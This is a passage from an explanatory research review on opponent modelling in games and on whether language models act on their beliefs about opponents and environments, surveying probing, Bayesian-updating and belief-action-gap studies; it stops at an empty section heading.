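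The agent can lose even if its estimate of how often the opponent plays each side stays accurate. Suppose it counts the opponent's past moves, plays whichever side has come up more often, and chooses heads on a tie. An opponent that alternates tails and heads will play the opposite side and win every round, even though the agent correctly estimates that heads comes up about half the time. A better model would capture the alternation, but as McCracken and Bowling point out, an opponent that can predict how a modelling agent will react can exploit it.

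Weis and colleagues froze a learned agent that adapts to its opponent, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptation to push the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms. With one training method, the new agent's average payoff was about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The frozen agent was exploitable because it adapted predictably, whether or not its beliefs were wrong.

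Being easy to influence is a weakness, but it can help when both players stand to gain. When two of these exploiting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although with one training method some pairs later returned to defection. Agents that were given a description of their opponent at the start, and so did not need to infer it, ended up defecting against each other. In matching pennies, no outcome benefits both players, so an agent gains nothing from being easy to influence.

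Opponents can also hide what they are. *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models an adversary that balances pursuing its own goal against imitating a neutral agent. By Bayes' rule, an observer should update as follows:

odds of hostile after = odds of hostile before × P(moves | hostile) / P(moves | neutral)

If one type of opponent perfectly imitates another, its actions are equally likely under either hypothesis, so watching it for longer doesn't help the agent tell which type it faces. An opponent can also mislead the agent into a false belief. In a simulation in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023), a pirate watches an agent's movements to infer where the agent is taking a valuable item. A deceptive agent lures the pirate to a false destination and then delivers the item safely.

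Modeling how an opponent will adapt can help when the opponent is still learning. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, note that models fitted to past play lag behind such opponents. Their agent simulates the opponent's best reply to the agent's current policy, then the best reply to its adjusted policy, and so on. It weights the resulting models by how well they predict the opponent's recent moves. This worked better than earlier methods against learning opponents, but the weights still depend on moves that the opponent chooses.

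An agent's evidence about its opponent can mislead it even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In poker, a player who folds doesn't show their cards. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that estimates of an opponent's strategy based only on revealed hands can settle on the wrong answer as data accumulate. Suppose an opponent either calls a bet and shows their hand, or folds. The revealed hands contain no folds, so an agent that looked only at those hands would conclude that the opponent never folds. Guo's solution uses the known odds of the deal to infer the hidden folds. If the opponent should have been dealt about 500 strong hands in 1,000 and called with 450 of them, then they must have folded about 50.

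When ordinary play reveals too little, Guo's agent steers some hands towards a point where the cards are shown. To do this, it uses only strategies whose worst-case expected payoff stays above a fixed floor. Guo's method for estimating the opponent's behaviour assumes the opponent doesn't adapt, so a hostile player could still mislead it. The floor holds against adaptive opponents too, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about them.

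## Do language models act on their beliefs about an opponent?

A language model usually has no separate component for modelling its opponent in a game. What it infers from the history in its prompt can affect its choice of move only through mechanisms it happened to learn in training. In some games this works well. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. Against programs with fixed patterns, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than the people did and reached their best win rate sooner. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b got worse as its games went on.

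Wang and colleagues then searched automatically for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The simplest good program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also accounted for the previous move. These programs describe behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside the models. A win rate can't show whether a losing player had the wrong belief or failed to use the right one. Three other studies from 2026 measured belief and action separately.

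### Internal and reported beliefs in three games

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three games. The models had to give their moves without writing any reasoning first. In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B for up to 30 rounds, with random payoffs, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability. The second is a version of three-player poker with 20 cards and three rounds of betting. The third is The Chameleon, in which four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The others then vote on who the chameleon is.

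The researchers compared the beliefs that their probes decoded just before each move with the model's answers to direct questions about the same game. The decoded beliefs were more accurate about the opponent's mix of moves, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The model's answers were more accurate only about the secret word. The researchers had no trained probe for that word and instead compared activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words.

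This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of labelled games and the models had no such practice. For example, if an opponent has played one round and chose A, the best estimate of its chance of playing A again is 2/3, because the researchers drew opponents' mixes uniformly. A probe can learn to give that estimate from its training games. A model that reports 100 per cent has seen the same move, but nobody told it how the researchers chose the opponents. Some of the difference between internal and reported beliefs may therefore arise because the probes had information about the experiment that the models lacked.

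Both kinds of belief were less accurate when working them out took more steps. When the prompt described two possible opponents by their mix of moves, probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each possible opponent had one mix for red rounds and another for blue rounds. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell in the same way, so the drop was not just due to linear probes missing information that was still there in another form.

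### Do the beliefs follow the evidence?

A player who learns during a game should also change its beliefs by the right amount after each move. To measure this, Sobotka and colleagues adapted the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, had introduced for ordinary text. For two possible types of opponent, Bayes' theorem fixes how far a new move should shift the log-odds between them:

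expected update = ln [ P(move | type 1) / P(move | type 2) ]

observed update = ln [ P(type 1) / P(type 2) ] after the move − the same quantity before it

The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many cases. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts, type 1 plays A 28 per cent of the time and type 2 plays it 63 per cent of the time. Seeing A should shift the log-odds of type 1 by ln(0.28/0.63), or −0.81, which takes an agent from 50 per cent confidence in type 1 to 31 per cent. An agent that stops at 40 per cent has shifted by −0.41, half the right amount. If all its updates are half the right size, its coefficient is still 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The shortfall does show in the slope of observed against expected updates, which would be 0.5 for this agent.

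Imran and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned for chat. For instance, they checked whether "I prefer reading social observers" moved a model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author. Across the ten models they tabulate, the coefficient generally rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5 14B. The slopes lay between 0.30 and 0.48, so each model moved less than half as far as its own probabilities implied it should. Imran and colleagues warn that the probability a model assigns to a piece of text may not be the belief that guides its actions.

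In the early rounds of Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount (a slope of about 1). But the coefficient for internal beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of those games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The slope also fell, so the beliefs increasingly moved too little. The decline was slower for the reported beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering.

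The decline could occur even if the models keep track of the evidence. Bayesian log-odds are a running total, in which the tenth move counts as much as the first. If a network instead tracks the proportion of moves that were A, the tenth move can change that proportion by at most a tenth, so each update is smaller than the last. Such a network could estimate the opponent's mix of moves very well while its confidence about the opponent's type remained far too low.

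### Would acting on the decoded belief pay more?

To test whether internal beliefs affect moves, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models along the probes' directions, for example towards the belief that the opponent usually plays B. They compared the result with what the model did when the opponent really played that way. In the matrix games, steering brought the model's action probabilities closer to that behaviour in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With gpt-oss-20b in poker it did no better than chance, and in The Chameleon it had almost no effect, though steering there used the same direction that had failed to identify the secret word. The 70 per cent figure counts any shift in the right direction, however small. It is evidence of a causal link, but a weak or unreliable one.

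The study found that in about 95 per cent of matrix games, a best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. For three reasons, this doesn't show that the models had accurate beliefs about what their opponents would do and almost always failed to act on them.

One is that the comparison sets a single action against the model's probabilities for both actions. If the best response to the decoded belief really is the better action, and the model gives it probability m, then

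gain = (1 − m) × (payoff of the better action − payoff of the other)

This is above zero whenever m is below 1. A model that chose correctly 99 per cent of the time would still count as one that could have earned more. The 95 per cent figure therefore measures how often the decoded belief pointed to the right action, and is little guide to how often the model chose the wrong one. Average payoffs are more informative. Llama's play earned 34.4 per cent of the difference in payoff between random and perfect play. It would earn the same by picking the better action about 67 per cent of the time, with each choice weighted by the payoff at stake. Best responses to its decoded beliefs earned about 97.5 per cent of the difference. Sobotka and colleagues also found that best responses still earned more than the model's play when they replaced the model's probabilities with its single most likely action.

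Llama played much worse than it could have, but most of the loss had nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, and in half of all such games one action has the higher payoff whichever move the opponent makes. Suppose a player ignores the history, assumes that every opponent plays A and B equally often, and picks the action with the higher average payoff. If opponents' mixes of A and B are drawn uniformly, as in the probing experiments, an exact calculation shows that this player picks the better action in 86 per cent of games.

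| Player | Share of the difference between random and perfect play |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% |
| Best response to an assumed 50:50 opponent (calculated) | 86.5% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 97.5% |

Only about 11 of the 63 points that separate Llama from the decoded belief depend on knowing anything about the particular opponent. Llama lost the rest by failing to compare the payoffs in its prompt, partly because it was biased towards the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favoured A when the researchers listed B first. The bias also helps to explain why writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves a great deal without reliably improving their payoffs, since a better belief is of little use to a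 model that has trouble choosing the best response to it.

The third problem is that the probe may not have decoded a belief the model held. The payoff comparison used the opponent's mix of moves, the variable that a predictor trained on the raw history estimated almost as well as the probe did. The activations contain the individual moves, so the probe may have counted them itself, which would show only what the model could have worked out. Sobotka and colleagues reply that later layers could read anything a linear probe can, and that the gap also appears for reported beliefs. These points are fair, but they show only that the information was available to the model, not that Llama formed a belief about its opponent and then acted against that belief.

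A model can also play well when probes decode its belief about the opponent poorly. In the hardest condition, each type of opponent had its own payoff table, from which the model had to derive how that type would play. Probes performed worst here, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type in 94 per cent of games. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it worked directly from the history and the payoffs, without forming a belief about the type. The score needs careful interpretation, however, because in the example they print, both types have equilibrium strategies that mix A and B. Against an opponent that plays such a strategy in this kind of game, both of the model's actions earn the same on average.

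### Giving a model the right belief

If a model plays badly because it has the wrong belief, supplying the right one should fix the problem. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tried this in a game of hide-and-seek with two places. The seeker gains a point if both players choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponent was a program that estimated the chance, b, that the model would choose place 1, and chose place 1 itself with probability q. The more sophisticated versions treated the model as a player that was learning about them. Because the researchers could read b and q from the program, they could separately score the model's estimate of the opponent's belief, its forecast of the opponent's action, and its own choice.

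GPT-5.4 was poor at working out the opponent's belief from the history. Over 24 games, the mean squared error of its reports of b was 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have scored by always answering "50 per cent". Asking it to state b before forecasting q didn't clearly improve the forecast, which had an error of about 0.06 either way. A small predictor had an error of 0.019 using the same histories, so they contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, although the predictor had the advantage of training on other games. When given the exact rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs, GPT-5.4 made forecasts within 0.001 of the truth in 52 of 54 cases, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

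For the main test, Xie and colleagues took 54 decisions from six recorded games and gave GPT-5.4 either its own earlier estimate of b or the true value.

| | Own estimate of b | True value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forecasting the opponent's move | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Choices that matched the best action | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

Supplying the true value of b raised the expected payoff by 0.19 points per decision, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.27. When the researchers instead supplied values from other games, the payoff was 0.30 points lower than with the true values, and so lower than with GPT-5.4's own estimates. GPT-5.4 was therefore responding to the content of the belief and not merely to its presence in the prompt.

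The sample is small, and decisions from the same game are not independent. The step from belief to action was also very easy. If the opponent expects the model to pick place 1, it will tend to hide in place 2 when it is hiding and will look in place 1 when it is seeking. In both cases, the model should pick place 2. GPT-5.4 could have scored 96.3 per cent by always picking the place the opponent didn't expect, without understanding how the opponent learned.

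Even so, a weaker model can fail at this simple step. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B had to write down its prediction of the opponent's move, then its best action, then its final action. The final action always matched the stated best action, but the stated best action was the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider and only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. In both roles it usually picked the place where it did not expect the opponent to be, which is correct for a hider and wrong for a seeker. The belief, the goal and the mistake are all in the written text, so the model's failure to act on its belief is visible without a probe. GPT-5.4 made no such error in any of the 54 cases of a similar test, though it had trouble forming the belief in this game.

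Training can target a model's beliefs about an opponent and its use of those beliefs separately. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a language model that first guesses the other player's private information and then chooses an action based on that guess. The training alternates between the two stages and rewards guesses that predict what the model observes next, so it needs no access to the hidden information. The resulting agent did better at bargaining and a small version of poker than one trained without the guessing stage, and tests that altered its guesses indicated that the guesses contributed to its choices. However, acting consistently with predictions does not ensure good results. After one of Xie and colleagues' training runs, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions and actions were consistent more than 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were worse than a constant 50 per cent and it lost points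 on average.

### Belief and action within a chain of thought

Neither of these studies shows when a belief forms relative to the decision. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows both through the lengthy reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B writes before it acts. The model played 250 games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five opponents. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model was given only the latest ten and, about the game's length, was told only that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round.

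After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was using, and whether the model would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer, so the study measures reported beliefs. The table shows how often the model identified its opponent, and the probability it gave to the best action, before the first sentence and after the last.

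| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim (defects for good after one defection) | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the model's last move) | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Before any reasoning, the model's choice hardly depended on the opponent. Defecting is the best action against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where cooperating is best, so the table implies that the model defected with a probability between 0.27 and 0.34 against all four. It already identified the opponent that always defects 91 per cent of the time, but defected against it with probability 0.94 only after reasoning. The model seems to have acted on its belief only once it had written out the steps between the belief and the action. The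 91 per cent may overstate how well it initially recognised this opponent, though, because a model inclined to answer "always defects" would score well here and badly against the opponents that always cooperate or play at random, which is the pattern this model showed.

Belief tended to change before action during the reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that, for all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. The belief reached its final value a median of 29 per cent of the way through the text against the opponent that always defects, 40 per cent against the one that always cooperates and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. The action did not settle until around 98 per cent. In one round against the opponent that always cooperates, the model concluded that the opponent had cooperated every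 time, and about five sentences later the model's probability of defecting rose sharply.

The typical order of the reasoning explains much of this. The model reviews the history, decides what kind of opponent it faces, and then works out the payoffs, which requires predicting the opponent's next move. The lead was also smaller when the opponent was hard to identify, presumably because the model kept changing its belief and had no stable basis for choosing an action. But if the model discusses the opponent first and the decision last, belief will lead action whether or not it causes it. Removing individual sentences sometimes changed the model's predictions for later ones, so the text had some effect on the reasoning that followed. The researchers did not insert a false belief partway through to see whether the action followed, which would have been a more direct test.

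### How tit-for-tat comes to look hostile

Reasoning made the model's choices worse only against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and defects only in reply to a defection, but the model often mistook it for an opponent that always defects.

The mistake builds up over the game. At some point the model defects, perhaps to collect the 5 points, and tit-for-tat defects in the next round. If the model treats this as aggression and defects again, tit-for-tat does too, and mutual defections accumulate. The model can see only the ten most recent rounds, so the early cooperation eventually drops out of view. Once all ten visible rounds are mutual defections, the model cannot use them to distinguish tit-for-tat from an opponent that always defects. The average probability that the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability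 of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

The model sometimes identified its opponent correctly and then changed its mind, so missing evidence doesn't fully explain its mistakes. In round 10 of one game, it was almost certain for about 17 sentences that it was playing tit-for-tat. It then returned to a defection in round 3, and within about eight sentences the belief had vanished and its probability of defecting had begun to rise. Of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong identification, 94.6 per cent had included the right one earlier. This high figure partly reflects that tit-for-tat was the model's first guess about half the time and that its beliefs swung widely as it reasoned. In another round, the Jacobian lens detected "exploit" in the activations 605 tokens before the word appeared in the text, so the idea of being exploited may have been present well before the model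 wrote about it.

Cooperating again would have been a cheap way to find out. With a 70 per cent chance of each further round, a point in every round from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.33 points, and that is what continued mutual defection offers. Suppose the model instead cooperates once, defects in the next round while it watches for the reply, and returns to cooperation for good if the opponent turns out to be tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, this plan is worth

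0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.7² × 0 + 0.7³ × 10 = 6.93

where 10 is the value of mutual cooperation from then on. Against an opponent that always defects, it costs 1 point. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the model gives tit-for-tat more than about a 22 per cent chance. A player could think it more likely than not that its opponent always defects and still do better by cooperating once. The model's error was partly one of belief, but it also failed to act on its uncertainty.

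### When a correct belief is needed

Against a random opponent, the model identified what it was facing only 26 per cent of the time and still gave the best action a probability of 0.87. If an opponent cooperates with probability q whatever the model does, the expected payoffs in a round are

cooperate: 3q

defect: 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every possible q, so the best action is the same whether the model thinks that a random opponent is random, always cooperates or always defects. The model had also come to favour defection in general. After reasoning, it defected with a probability of at least 0.83 against all three of these opponents, and 0.65 even against tit-for-tat. This general tendency would be expected to produce a high score against the random opponent, so that score is poor evidence that the model acted on a belief. The score against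 grim is also inflated. Once the model has defected, grim never cooperates again, so defecting is the best action from then on. A round-by-round score doesn't count the payoff lost in later rounds because of the first defection.

The model's best move in this game depends on whether its moves will affect the opponent's later ones. If they won't, it should defect. If the opponent is tit-for-tat and has just cooperated, cooperating throughout earns 10 points and defecting throughout earns 5 + 0.7 × 3.33, or 7.33. Confusing tit-for-tat with an opponent that always defects therefore lost the model points, but confusing a random opponent with one that always defects did not, because defecting is the best response to both.

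Hide-and-seek instead has a sharp threshold, like the earlier file example. An inaccurate estimate of q leads to the wrong choice only if it falls on the wrong side of 0.5. A model's payoffs can therefore improve while its estimates remain inaccurate, as Xie and colleagues point out.

| | Matrix games | Hide-and-seek | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers measured belief | Probes and direct questions | Direct questions, scored against the opponent's own numbers | Multiple-choice questions after each sentence of reasoning |
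| When the best action depends on the opponent | In half of the games | Whenever q could be on either side of 0.5 | When the opponent may react to the model's moves |
| Clearest failure | Llama often chose the action with the lower payoff | GPT-5.4 could not infer the opponent's belief from its moves | The model mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects |

A model with a fixed habit can also seem to act on its beliefs by coincidence. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) allowed for this when comparing the moves of three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters with the beliefs the models stated in a separate query. The models played five games against four opponents and put between 39 and 53 per cent of their probability on a best response to the stated belief, compared with the 36 to 38 per cent expected by chance. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game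 and opponent in which an equilibrium player would vary its action, the model never varied its own. Where the models did respond to the situation, agreement between their moves and stated beliefs was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

Newer models do better, but the gap between their beliefs and their actions seems to return when beliefs matter more. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini, answering without a chain of thought, would have gained by playing the best response to its own reported belief in only 8.5 per cent of matrix games with two actions, but in 28.1 per cent of those with three. The third action makes the arithmetic harder. It also cuts the chance that one action is best against every possible move from a half to a ninth, so the model much more often needs to use its belief about its opponent to play well.

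## Why does a model with the right information still choose the wrong action?

Llama often failed to compare the payoffs in its prompt, so most of what it lost in the matrix games had little to do with its opponent. Models also fail this way in tasks with no opponent, where the right action is easier to establish. Okcu and colleagues studied these failures in the most detail, recording 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b over 200 attempts at their key-and-door grid. At each step the model could see the whole map and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing and then chose a direction.

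### Splitting regret in two

For each decision, Okcu and colleagues estimated what the model believed and what it valued. Probes for its position, the key and the door gave the beliefs. To get the values, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a value for each state that makes the model's observed moves likely. Let V(a, s) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let P(s) be the decoded belief. Three quantities then matter:

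informed = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ V(a, s)

best = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) V(a, s)

chosen = Σₛ P(s) V(action taken, s)

The first is what the model could expect if it learned the true state before choosing. The second is the expected value of the best single action given its belief, and the third is that of the action it took. The expected regret is the first minus the third, and adding and subtracting the second splits it into two parts:

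informed − chosen = (best − chosen) + (informed − best) = R + I

R is the belief-action gap and I is the value of perfect information.

Suppose there are two possible states, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and two actions, each worth 1 in its own state and 0 in the other. An agent knows these probabilities but not the state, and it takes the second action, which has an expected value of 0.4. The first action has an expected value of 0.6, and an agent that knew the state would get 1. The regret is therefore 0.6, of which 0.2 (R) comes from choosing the worse action given the agent's belief and 0.4 (I) comes from not knowing the state.

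Okcu and colleagues compared the choices the model made straight after the prompt with those it made after reasoning.

| | All decisions | States the probes had not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
| Uncertainty of decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 → 2.085 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

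R fell by more than 40 per cent across all decisions, while the decoded beliefs became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs about the grid but did not make those beliefs more certain.

### Does R measure a failure to act on beliefs?

A vaguer belief can lower R even when the action stays the same. In the two-state example, if the probe had given each state a probability of 0.5, the same action would have had an R of 0 and an I of 0.5. If the probe had given the first state a probability of 1, R would have been 1 and I would have been 0. In unseen states of the grid, the probe's accuracy on the model's exact position fell from 34.8 per cent before reasoning to 13.1 per cent after it. Three quarters of the fall in R in these states was offset by a rise in I, and the total regret hardly changed.

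The model probably did not lose track of its location either. When asked directly about nearby walls, the key and the door at various points in its reasoning, it stayed about 83 per cent accurate and became slightly more certain. The later probes read only the last three tokens of reasoning, where the model may mainly be encoding its decision.

A bigger problem is that the inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's actions in unseen states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Guessing among the four directions would get 25 per cent right. The fitting procedure picks values that make the model's own choices look good, so a better fit tends to lower R whether or not the model uses its beliefs better. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the two sets of values separately, so 0.467 and 0.268 are not strictly on the same scale.

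A control experiment shows that the method can work. Replacing the model's actions with those of a planner that always takes a shortest route greatly improved the fit, and in a separate four-room grid the fit rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations therefore held enough information to rank the moves well, but the model's choices did not follow that ranking. This is better evidence of a gap than the fall in R, though the fitting procedure may have done some of the ranking. A fairer measure of R would use the same values in both conditions, such as the number of moves left to the goal.

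Deb and Krishnan (2026) state the costs in *STOCKTAKE* rather than inferring values. Their agents manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion affect supply and demand. A score of 0 matches a simple ordering rule that uses no warning signs, and a score of 1 matches a Bayesian program that receives the same weekly figures as the agent. Because the program has no access to the hidden state either, the agent's shortfall from 1 doesn't include the value of perfect information.

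Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 named 84 to 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Yet their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and the two models that scored below 0 named problems slightly faster than the other two. Those two also ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, which suggests they spent too much on protection. But naming a problem is only part of having the right belief about it. The Bayesian program had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. A model that recognised the congestion but expected it to last too long would have a wrong belief, and Deb and Krishnan's scoring method would attribute the resulting loss to a failure to act.

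### Settling too early

A model may choose the wrong action because it settles on one before using all its information. To find out when gpt-oss-20b settled, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose. In the median decision, the forced choice stopped changing 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning text. Where the text also contained a stated decision, it appeared a median of 523 tokens after the forced choice stopped changing.

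The model's preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, so it had not just stuck with its first idea. The second half of the reasoning may still be useful, because a model that has found the right move may spend the rest of the text checking it. Early settling would explain the errors only if the model settled sooner on wrong actions than on right ones, or if it later wrote down evidence against its choice and ignored it.

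Changes in the model's preferred move seldom followed a correction of the facts. Okcu and colleagues examined 682 of these changes. They asked the model six questions before and after each one: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

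However, none of the six questions was about the route. A model can correctly believe that the way left is open and be wrong about whether it leads to the key. The grid has 142 possible states, but six yes-or-no questions have at most 64 combinations of answers, so many states share the same answers. Some of the states that share answers almost certainly require different moves, so a model that answers all six questions correctly may still lack a belief it needs to choose the right one.

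### Facts that the model does not combine

According to *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a set of factual questions can support a diagnosis of bad decision-making only if all situations with the same correct answers also share at least one correct action. Otherwise, a model could answer every question correctly and still lack the information it needs to choose correctly.

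Researchers tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 faster systems that score a list of options without writing out reasoning. Each system had to choose an action and, separately, answer factual questions about the same situation. The six most accurate systems answered every question correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of the cases where they chose the wrong action.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because accurate systems answer all the questions correctly in most situations, so most of their errors would fall in those situations anyway. GPT-6.1 answered all the questions correctly in 94 per cent of situations, which contained 85 per cent of its errors. It chose wrongly in about 10 per cent of the situations it had read correctly and 30 per cent of the others, so misreading still mattered. Some actions counted as errors were also as good as the official answer.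 In three simulated environments, an exact search found that this was true of between 34 and 96 per cent of GPT-6.1's "wrong" actions after a correct reading.

Li and colleagues then built 1,200 situations that pass their test. Each has four rules in order of priority, and the system must apply the first one whose condition holds. A history of events establishes eight facts, of which only four matter. A commercial system called JEV could answer nearly all the questions about these four facts, and it chose perfectly when given a plain list of the facts. It chose correctly only 79 per cent of the time when given the history instead. In half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In most of the rest, it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant.

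Adding JEV's own answers to the prompt raised its accuracy to 97 per cent, and combining them with ordinary code raised it to 99.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that JEV could find the facts and apply the rules, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Another system, Clef, improved by 33 percentage points when the researchers removed the irrelevant facts, so its main problem was distraction. GPT-6.1, which could reason before answering, scored 93 per cent from the history. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so it mostly failed by misreading the history.

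In simulated household tasks, JEV's accuracy rose from 72 to 77 per cent when researchers listed the relevant facts, and to 88 per cent when they instead stated the next step of the plan, such as fetching an object. When JEV had to identify the next step itself, it was right only two thirds of the time. Much of its apparent failure to act on the facts therefore came from difficulty working out a plan from them.

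### Greedy and habitual choices

A model may also work out which action is best and then take another that has already paid off. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a set of buttons that pay random amounts around unknown averages. The player has 50 presses and tries to earn as much as possible. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B follow a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, which gives each button a score:

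score = average payout so far + a bonus that shrinks as the player presses the button more

In a simple version, the bonus after n presses is √(1/n). A button that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 1.04, and one that has averaged 1.13 over three presses scores 1.71. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule selects every button once before repeating any.

The model wrote out the scores and then chose a button. Its scores pointed to the right button in about 90 per cent of steps (the paper's text gives 87 per cent, but its breakdown adds up to 90). The model pressed the right button in only 24 per cent of those steps. In 64 per cent of them, it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

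These figures exaggerate how many separate mistakes the model made. The best button overall can differ from the best one already tried only while some button remains untried, so every greedy choice is a failure to try something new. A model that leaves one button untried counts as wrong again at every later step. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B earned almost as much as the rule. It could evidently use what it knew about the buttons it had tried, but it seldom explored without being made to.

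When the researchers repeated one action many times in Gemma 2 2B's history, the model chose that action 96 per cent of the time, even when another had earned a higher reward. The 27B model did so only 14 per cent of the time.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for the payouts they earned. Both models earned more after this training, and the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Where the history contained few repetitions, the share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

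According to the paper, training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but these results concern exploration and payoffs, and the gap was measured directly only in the untrained 27B model. *PaperGuide* (2026) applied a similar button test to an agent trained to read scientific papers. When its reasoning was correct, the trained agent took the correct action 50.3 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on 41.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models reasoned correctly in fewer than 17 per cent of steps.

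A system may also keep to an action out of habit after the facts have changed. In a customer-service test, Li and colleagues edited one field of a record so that the company's policy required a different action. Four of the systems, including JEV and Clef, answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22 to 57 per cent of cases.

### Preferences for particular labels

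Some habits are tied to the name of an action, like Llama's preference for the letter A in the matrix games. gpt-oss-20b may have a similar habit in the grid. In decisions where it eventually moved right, it gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 before it began to reason. The corresponding figures were 0.37 for left and 0.14 each for up and down. Some of this difference may arise because moves to the right were easier to work out on the one map Okcu and colleagues used.

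Researchers can test for label bias by renaming or shuffling the labels while keeping everything else the same. When Schmied and colleagues replaced coloured buttons with numbered options, the share of the ten options that Gemma 2 27B tried rose from 65 per cent to almost 90 per cent. The model still behaved greedily, but the degree depended a good deal on the wording. Label bias therefore can't explain the whole gap between knowledge and action in that experiment, though it can make a measured gap larger or smaller for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

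### Which step of the reasoning fails?

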